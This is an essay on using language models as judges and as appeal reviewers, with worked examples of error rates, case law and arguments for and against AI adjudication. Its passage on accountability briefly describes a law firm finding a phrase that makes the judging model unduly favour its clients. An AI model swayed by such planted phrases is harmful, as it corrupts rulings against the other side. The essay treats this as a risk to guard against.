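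Some test appeals should contain only a confident claim that the ruling is wrong, with no new argument. A good reviewer reverses about as many rulings with that claim as without it. Other test appeals should make a good point badly, as Mrs Hale might on a form she finds confusing. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes a related test in which four language models of differing quality argue both sides of real appeals that divided the judges. This can show whether an AI judge favours certain advocates regardless of the merits.

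### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a reviewer corrects 70 of 100 planted errors. The usual 95% interval, a range of true correction rates that fit this result reasonably well, is:

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.70 ± 0.09

The true rate could therefore be from about 61% to 79%. With 400 planted errors, the margin of error falls to about 4.5 points. A court should not prefer one reviewer to another because it scored a few points higher in a small test, although testing both on the same cases makes the comparison more precise.

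The calculation assumes that the errors are a fair sample and independent of one another. A hundred versions of the same misread email would provide much less information than a hundred unrelated errors. Repeating the test on the same cases doesn't solve this. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 usable ratings in their main experiment, but based their margins of error on the 20 texts the models had rated.

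A high correction rate is also not enough by itself. If *w* is the share of appealed rulings that are wrong, *c* the correction rate and *f* the false reversal rate, appeals reduce errors only if:

*w* × *c* > (1 − *w*) × *f*

A reviewer that corrects 70% of wrong rulings and reverses 10% of right ones will make more corrections than false reversals only if more than one in eight appealed rulings are wrong. If only 5% are wrong, 1,000 appeals would produce 35 corrections and 95 false reversals. The same reviewer would look excellent on a test set with 100 wrong rulings and 100 right ones, where it would make 70 corrections and 10 false reversals.

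The organisation also needs to audit rulings that nobody appealed. In the invented 1,000 cases, nobody appealed 850 of the rulings, and 40 of those are wrong. A random sample of 200 from the 850 would contain about nine of these errors, which a study of appeals would miss. In Michigan, about 85% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, so auditors who checked just 50 could have expected to find more than 40 mistakes without waiting for anyone to appeal. The organisation should repeat the test and the audit whenever it changes a model or its instructions.

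### What a meaningful appeal needs

A reviewer can do well in these tests and still not provide a meaningful appeal. At a minimum, the reviewer needs the power to reverse the decision, independence from whoever made it, and access to the record. The losing party needs reasons for the result, and someone has to be accountable for it. A second model can meet only some of these conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Can a second model meet it? |
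|---|---|---|
| Power to reverse | The reviewer can replace the decision or order a new one | Yes, if the law allows it and the organisation must carry out the result |
| Independence | The first decision-maker does not control the reviewer, and their errors are not too closely related | Partly: another body can run it, but it may share the first model's blind spots |
| Access to the record | The reviewer gets all the evidence and can ask for what is missing | Mostly: it can read the file and ask written questions, but cannot watch a witness |
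| Reasons | The loser learns why the appeal failed and can check the grounds | Partly: it can write clear reasons, but they may not be what produced the result |
| Accountability | A person or body must answer for mistakes and put them right | No, but the body that runs it can |

Human reviewers don't automatically meet all these conditions either. An official who reconsiders Mrs Hale's claim is not independent if they work in the department that refused it, and an official with four minutes for the file has access to the record but not enough time to read it properly.

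Accountability is also weaker than it looks. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* notes that judges face few formal consequences for errors that AI introduces into their rulings, while lawyers risk sanctions. It cites a bill the California Senate passed in January 2026 that would bar judges from delegating decisions to AI.

If a tribunal lets a second model decide Mrs Hale's appeal, it should name a person who can reopen the case when she shows that the model never read the hospital letter. That person also needs the authority to stop the tribunal from using the model if the same mistake turns up in other cases.

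## The argument that human judges also err and have appeals

A department that wants to automate claims like Mrs Hale's can answer complaints about machine error with a comparison. Human judges get cases wrong too, and nobody proposes to abolish them. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

1. Human judges make mistakes.
2. People accept this because appeals correct some of the mistakes at a tolerable cost.
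3. An AI system with its own appeals could leave no more harm than the judges do.
4. If it does, people should accept it too.

The argument is utilitarian, meaning that all that matters about a legal system is the sum of its consequences for everyone. It requires only that first decisions and appeals together do no worse than the present system, so the machine doesn't have to be very good. Whether they would do no worse depends on facts about human judges that are hard to establish, and some critics think even good results would not be enough.

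### Adding up the costs

The quantity to minimise has four parts:

total cost = harm from remaining errors + cost of deciding + cost of appeals + cost of delay

A full-day hearing for every benefit claim would prevent many errors, but it would be very expensive and keep claimants like Mrs Hale waiting for years. Appeals reserve the extra effort for decisions that somebody contests.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) why appeals can be good value. Losing parties often know whether the decision was wrong, and the state doesn't. Someone with a good case is more likely to win an appeal, so she has more reason to spend time or money on one than someone who rightly lost. If the state sets the right fees or subsidies, most appeals will come from people with good cases. The state can then find many errors by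 reviewing few decisions, which may cost less than making every first hearing more accurate.

Appeals to a language model could weaken this sorting if they take two minutes and cost nothing, because people who rightly lost would have little reason not to try. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with an error correlation of 0.21, 64 errors remained when 60% of wronged parties and 10% of those who rightly lost appealed. If half of those who rightly lost appealed, 93 errors would remain, because the second model would correct 43 wrong rulings but overturn 36 right ones.

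American constitutional law contains a similar calculation. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefit after reading medical reports and a questionnaire. He could have a hearing afterwards but not before. To decide what procedure the Constitution required, the Supreme Court weighed:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly deprive someone of it, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
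- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. The Court thought that disability decisions usually depended on routine medical reports, so a hearing beforehand would add little. A department could use the same reasoning to defend using a model that reads documents. Mrs Hale could reply that her claim depends on what happens when she cooks, which no doctor has seen.

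The administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw soon objected that the *Mathews* test counts accuracy and money but neglects dignity and equality. People make much the same complaint about the argument for AI judges.

### How often human judges are wrong

Nobody knows how often judges err, because there is no answer key for real cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the legal correctness of an opinion "intrinsically difficult to measure". But judges who hear similar cases sometimes disagree so much that some of them must be wrong.

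*Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, reports that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. If both heard a similar mix of cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them. When two judges give opposite answers, one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least 83%, an average of more than 41%. This was an extreme pair and most courts are presumably much better, but it is solid evidence that judges err.

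Official statistics report reversal rates instead, and these vary widely. In recent years, British tribunals have found for the claimant in roughly two-thirds of hearings about the Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for adults of working age. Yet those hearings overturned only a few per cent of all first decisions, because most claimants never reached a hearing. US federal appeal courts reverse fewer than one in ten of the cases they decide on the merits, while the Supreme Court, which chooses its cases, reverses about two-thirds.

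None of these figures is an error rate. People appeal selectively, so the share of appeals that succeed depends on who appeals. A tribunal may grant a benefit that an official reasonably refused, because it has seen a letter the official never received. An appeal court that defers to the first judge will uphold some findings that it thinks are probably wrong. Reviewers also make mistakes.

In *Mathews*, the two sides gave reversal rates for disability decisions ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The Court treated the figures as relevant but warned that "bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of fairness.

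### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann asked 61 US federal judges to decide a car accident case, giving them realistic materials and 50 minutes. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with those judges by giving it the same case.

The judges had to choose which state's law applied. If two people who live in Kansas crash in Nebraska and one sues the other in Wyoming, the court follows a fixed rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened, which is Nebraska. A South Dakota court would use a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers took that to be Kansas, where both parties live. They also varied the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic.

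GPT-5 followed the law in every case and the judges did so in 52%, according to Sud.ua's *GPT-5 здобув перемогу над суддями-людьми у юридичному протистоянні*. The French account *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* compares the judges' result to a coin toss. With only 61 judges, their true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 65%, so chance does not explain the gap between them and GPT-5.

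An "error" here meant a departure from what the researchers took the law to require. Whether a judge erred in South Dakota is debatable, because the state's modern standard leaves the judge to weigh several connections, including the place of the accident. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, report that judges who should have applied that standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident. Some may have missed the difference between the two approaches, and others may have thought the place of the accident mattered more than the parties' addresses. Mistakes under Wyoming's fixed rule are harder to excuse, and there too the judges were less predictable than the researchers had expected.

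Posner and Saran say that a departure may be a legitimate use of discretion, and they leave open whether strict obedience makes a model a better or a worse judge. Their often-quoted remark that the "apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength" comes from their earlier paper on GPT-4o, and Norton and Rapoport were already quoting it in August 2025.

Every judge and every model faced versions of a single problem, which is much less evidence than scores on 61 different disputes would be, so the result shouldn't be treated as a general error rate of 48% for judges and zero for machines. A federal judge would also normally have law clerks to research such a point. The choice of model mattered a great deal too. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law 92% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed it 50% of the time, slightly less often than the judges.

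Comparisons in criminal justice have a firmer benchmark, because researchers can check whether a released defendant was arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still find mixed results on whether algorithms predict better than judges. One difficulty is that nobody can observe what a defendant kept in jail would have done if released. In a review they cite, six pretrial tools scored from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores are weak evidence about language models, but they show that a machine can be consistent and still only moderately accurate.

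### Comparing the two systems

An invented example shows what the argument needs. Judges decide 1,000 cases and get 150 wrong. Appealing is slow and stressful, so only 20% of wronged parties do it, along with 3% of the others. The appeal judges correct 70% of the wrong rulings they hear and wrongly reverse 5% of the right ones:

errors left = 150 − (30 × 0.70) + (25.5 × 0.05) ≈ 130

The AI system with two models leaves 64 people with a wrong result. Its first model could be wrong in about 22% of cases before the system left as many wrong results as the judges' system, provided that the reviewing model still corrected the same share of wrong rulings and overturned the same share of right ones. If the reviewing model got worse along with the first, the limit would be about 19%. A model that errs more often than a judge could therefore be part of a system that leaves fewer people with a wrong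 result.

This happens because, in the example, three times as many wronged parties appeal against the machine. The cases in the table differ in who appeals and who hears the appeals.

| System | Errors at first instance | Wronged parties who appeal | Others who appeal | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, appeals hard to use | 150 | 20% | 3% | 130 |
| Judges, appeals easy to use | 150 | 60% | 10% | 91 |
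| AI with a reviewing model, appeals hard to use | 100 | 20% | 3% | 88 |
| AI with a reviewing model, appeals easy to use | 100 | 60% | 10% | 64 |
| AI with human appeal judges, appeals easy to use | 100 | 60% | 10% | 63 |

If people appealed the machine's rulings as rarely as they appeal judges' rulings, the AI system would keep its advantage only while the first model erred in less than about 15% of cases, the judges' own error rate. Making human appeals easier would remove 39 errors without any AI. A department that cites the 64 against the 130 is therefore comparing an easy appeal with a difficult one, as well as a machine with a person. It could use some of the money that automation saves to make appeals to people easier.

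The last two rows can be used to answer the question in *Mathews* about the value of an extra safeguard. If a human appeal costs £600, 150 of them cost £90,000. Replacing the reviewing model with a person prevents about two more errors, at around £45,000 each, which few governments would pay for a small benefit claim. But at the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found for strong models, the reviewing model leaves 80 errors, and a human reviewer would prevent about 18 more, at £5,000 each. The value of a human appeal therefore depends heavily on how many mistakes the two models share.

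Including money in the comparison can also distort the argument. Suppose that each remaining error does £2,000 of harm, a judge's first decision costs £200, and a model's decision costs £5 at either stage. Leaving delay aside, the judges' system costs about £493,000 for 1,000 cases: £260,000 in harm, £200,000 for first decisions and £33,000 for appeals. The AI system costs about £134,000, nearly all of it in harm. On these figures, the AI system could leave 243 errors, almost twice as many as the judges, before it cost more than the judges' system.

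The department argued that the AI system would do no more *harm*. A sum of savings and losses can favour the system even if harm increases, because the department's savings can outweigh losses to people like Mrs Hale. Anyone who uses that sum to defend an AI system should therefore also set a limit on remaining errors that applies however much the system saves.

Some errors also do more harm than others. A wrongful refusal may leave Mrs Hale without money for food, while a wrongful award costs the department a little. Suppose that a refusal counts as three times as bad, and that the judges' 130 errors are half refusals and half awards. The judges' weighted total is then 260. An AI system that left 88 errors, all of them wrongful refusals, would score 264, slightly worse than the judges despite making far fewer mistakes. The models in the Kleros disputes ruled mostly for the company, so an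 imbalance like this is quite possible.

Published reversal rates would mislead people about whether judges or the AI system make more mistakes. In the example, the AI system makes a third fewer mistakes than judges. But when its appeals are easy to use, they overturn 50 of every 1,000 of its decisions, while appeals overturn about 22 of every 1,000 decisions by judges.

### One mistake in thousands of cases

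The largest difference between the systems is how much their readings vary, which the averages don't show. Among 100 judges, some will read "safely" too strictly and others too generously, but one model applies the same reading to every claimant.

Suppose an instruction is wrong for people with infrequent seizures, who make up 3% of claimants. All of them qualify, but the first model refuses them all, and the reviewing model upholds every refusal because it has the same instruction. The AI system then leaves about 93 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 64, which is still fewer than the judges' 130. The two systems leave the same number of errors when such a fault affects about 7% of cases.

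A fault on that scale is quite plausible, and the one in MiDAS was far larger. Calculating an expected error rate from tests on ordinary cases while ignoring the chance of such a fault would be reckless. A public body should ask how bad its worst year could be and how long it would take to notice such a fault.

Even at 3%, the distribution of errors may matter more than their total. People with infrequent seizures have no chance of winning under the faulty instruction, whereas most of them might have got the right answer from human judges. A utilitarian can object that a wrongful refusal does the same harm whoever receives it, but many people would think it worse to deny one group any chance of winning than to spread the same number of mistakes more widely.

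Human courts can also repeat an error for years. In cases connected with Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices. The courts trusted the computer records, and the defendants could not get the evidence to disprove them. In 2024 Parliament cancelled hundreds of the convictions by statute because individual appeals were taking too long. Having different judges gave little protection, because they all received the same bad evidence.

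A repeated machine error is easier to correct than scattered human ones. Once somebody finds it, the department can correct the instruction, rerun every affected case and pay everyone it wrongly refused. Finding the strict judges among 100 and reopening their old decisions would be much harder. But this only helps if the person who finds the error can make the department act, and the tribunal members who rejected the Robodebt calculations could not do that.

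### Whether good results are enough

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) gives the fullest defence of judging a machine by its results. Volokh argues that if a system reliably writes opinions that people regard as sound, they should accept it as a judge without asking how it produced them.

Volokh proposes testing the program against, say, ten people of average ability in the same job. Each would complete ten tasks, and experts would mark the work without knowing who wrote it. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average. It doesn't have to beat the best judge in the country, because that judge can't hear every case. A program meant for a supreme court would have to match the people who might plausibly sit on one. Volokh would also require written opinions, because a bare result would not be credible.

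For questions of law, the experts would ask which opinion is most persuasive. This is the weakest part of the proposal. A contest of persuasion could reward fluent mistakes, because good reasoning and right outcomes were almost unrelated in the experiment on European Court of Human Rights cases. (Volokh would test findings of fact in another way.)

He also suggests promoting the program in stages. It would start by drafting opinions, and if judges consistently adopted the drafts, the court would eventually let it decide cases. That would work if judges read the drafts critically. But if they approve them out of habit, as Vos fears, the adoption rate would reflect how busy the judges are rather than how good the drafts are.

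Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even perfect results would not be enough. He imagines a "syntax monster" that uses only statistical patterns in earlier texts to predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. It rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. An accurate explanation of how the monster produced the ruling would describe only which patterns of characters tend to follow others. It would not address what Tom wanted to know, which is what makes it right that he should pay.

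Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that current AI, and any future AI that works from correlations, has the same defect. He accepts that the monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast needs no moral or legal justification, but a court ruling does need one because it orders somebody to do something. Greater accuracy can't answer his objection, since it doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes.

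*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) raises a related objection to using language models to interpret legal texts. It calls the practice "Potemkin interpretation", an attractive front with nothing behind it, and argues that words on a page are not enough for legitimate legal interpretation.

Volokh would reply that Tom can read the opinion. A language model, unlike Ebrahimi Afrouzi's honest monster, can write that Tom promised to pay, that Chris did the work, and that the law enforces such promises. If those statements are true, Tom has a justification, whoever or whatever wrote them. An appeal court can test that justification as it would a judge's reasons.

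Ebrahimi Afrouzi can answer that the model did not decide *because* of the promise. The experiments in which models kept their verdicts after researchers swapped the legal authority give him some support. But a milder version of the charge also applies to human judges. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner described a gap between how judges publicly justify decisions and how they reach them. He added that models learn only from the public justifications.

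The objection therefore seems strongest where the law leaves a real choice. Posner said of such close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." When two answers are both defensible, the loser can reasonably want a decision from someone who weighed the reasons and could have decided the other way. If a contract clause settles the dispute, Tom loses little when a machine points to it.

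### A right to a human judge

A utilitarian calculation can't easily refute a claim to a right, because a right is supposed to hold even when ignoring it would save money. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued in a 2025 report to the General Assembly that people have a right to a human judge. She connected it to the right to a fair trial before an independent tribunal.

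The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a hearing by a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal" and gives anyone convicted of a crime the right to have a higher tribunal review the case. It doesn't specify that the tribunal must be human, and its drafters in the 1950s and 1960s had no reason to address the question. The text can therefore be read as requiring human judges or as permitting AI ones.

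Her argument about independence is stronger. The US Constitution protects federal judges from dismissal and pay cuts so that the government cannot punish them for ruling against it. A model has no such protection, so a government department that keeps losing cases could order a new version, change the model's instructions or find another supplier, and might describe each change as an improvement. Giving the courts control of the model would help, but they would still depend on a company that could have its own cases before them.

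In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at Chicago, examines possible reasons for a right to have a human make the state's decisions, including people's interest in taking part, the need for reasons and the wish for individual treatment. He finds no general justification. Human officials often give poor reasons and treat people as members of a category, and he thinks there are better remedies for inaccurate or badly reasoned machine decisions than handing them to a person. He tentatively suggests that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would have a better foundation.

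In statistics, a system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the rulings it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. A claimant with Huq's right could demand evidence of this for cases like hers. Such evidence is scarce even for the older tools, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few studies of risk scores measure calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated system would give some people the wrong result, so Huq's right would need an appeal as much as Satterthwaite's does.

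The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. A state could let a model make the first decision in a small benefit claim and guarantee a human judge on appeal to anyone who asks. That would satisfy someone who wants access to a human judge, but not someone who thinks only a person may exercise judicial power. The stricter view is more convincing for prison sentences than for a £2,000 dispute over an oven.

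### Who answers for a wrong decision

Critics also object that nobody is accountable for what a model decides. The department can reply that judges are hardly accountable either. A judge who makes an honest mistake keeps the job, and in the United States the person it harmed generally can't sue the judge.

Judges, however, don't want to be seen to be wrong. In a second article, *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), Shavell argued that the threat of reversal encourages judges to decide properly even in cases that nobody appeals. If so, human appeals prevent errors as well as correcting them, and without them there would be more than the 150 errors in the example. A model has no reputation to protect, and even after 50 reversals it will decide the next case the same way unless somebody changes it.

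Engineers can do more to correct a model than a court can do to correct a judge. They can test a model on 1,000 old cases before it decides a real one, compare two versions on identical files, and withdraw the worse one the same day. But they need a reason to act. Reversal may embarrass a judge even if no rule penalises it, while a supplier with a fixed contract may never hear that its model's ruling was reversed. A public body could give the supplier a reason to act by publishing every reversal and cutting its payments when audits find too many errors.

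Volokh regards hacking and the exploitation of glitches as the most serious practical concern, and they are also a problem for accountability. A law firm that finds a phrase that makes the model unduly favour its clients could use it in hundreds of cases and might not be breaking any rule, whereas a litigant who bribes a judge corrupts one person and risks prison. If the phrase has the same effect on the reviewing model, the other side's appeals will fail.

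### What people regard as fair

The calculation can also include public acceptance, because people who think a machine's ruling is unfair may ignore it, appeal without good grounds or lose respect for the courts.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments on how fair people think human and AI judges are. The researchers described legal proceedings to members of the public, varied whether the judge was a person or an AI system, and asked how fair the procedure was. People rated the human judge as fairer. The researchers then varied whether the parties got a hearing and how easy the decision was to interpret. Hearings and easily interpreted decisions both made the AI proceedings seem fairer, and in some comparisons people rated an AI judge that offered them about as fair as a human judge who did not.

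The preference for human judges seemed to come mainly from a belief that they would be more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether the judge could understand the parties' point of view, or whether the parties had a chance to speak, mattered less. This supports Vos's view that confidence will follow reliability more than it supports the view that people will always want a human. If people stopped believing that human judges were more accurate, much of the preference could disappear.

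The participants were judging descriptions, though, and had not lost anything. Mrs Hale might feel differently after a model refused her benefit, and differently again after a second model agreed with the first. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, so people may now imagine an AI judge quite differently.

A hearing can also make a procedure seem fairer without making it more accurate. A department could add a chat window in which the model thanks Mrs Hale for explaining her seizures, but leave her answers out of the file the model uses to decide her claim. She might rate the procedure highly if she didn't know this. If the department wants credit for giving her a hearing, it should be able to show that what claimants say there sometimes changes the result.
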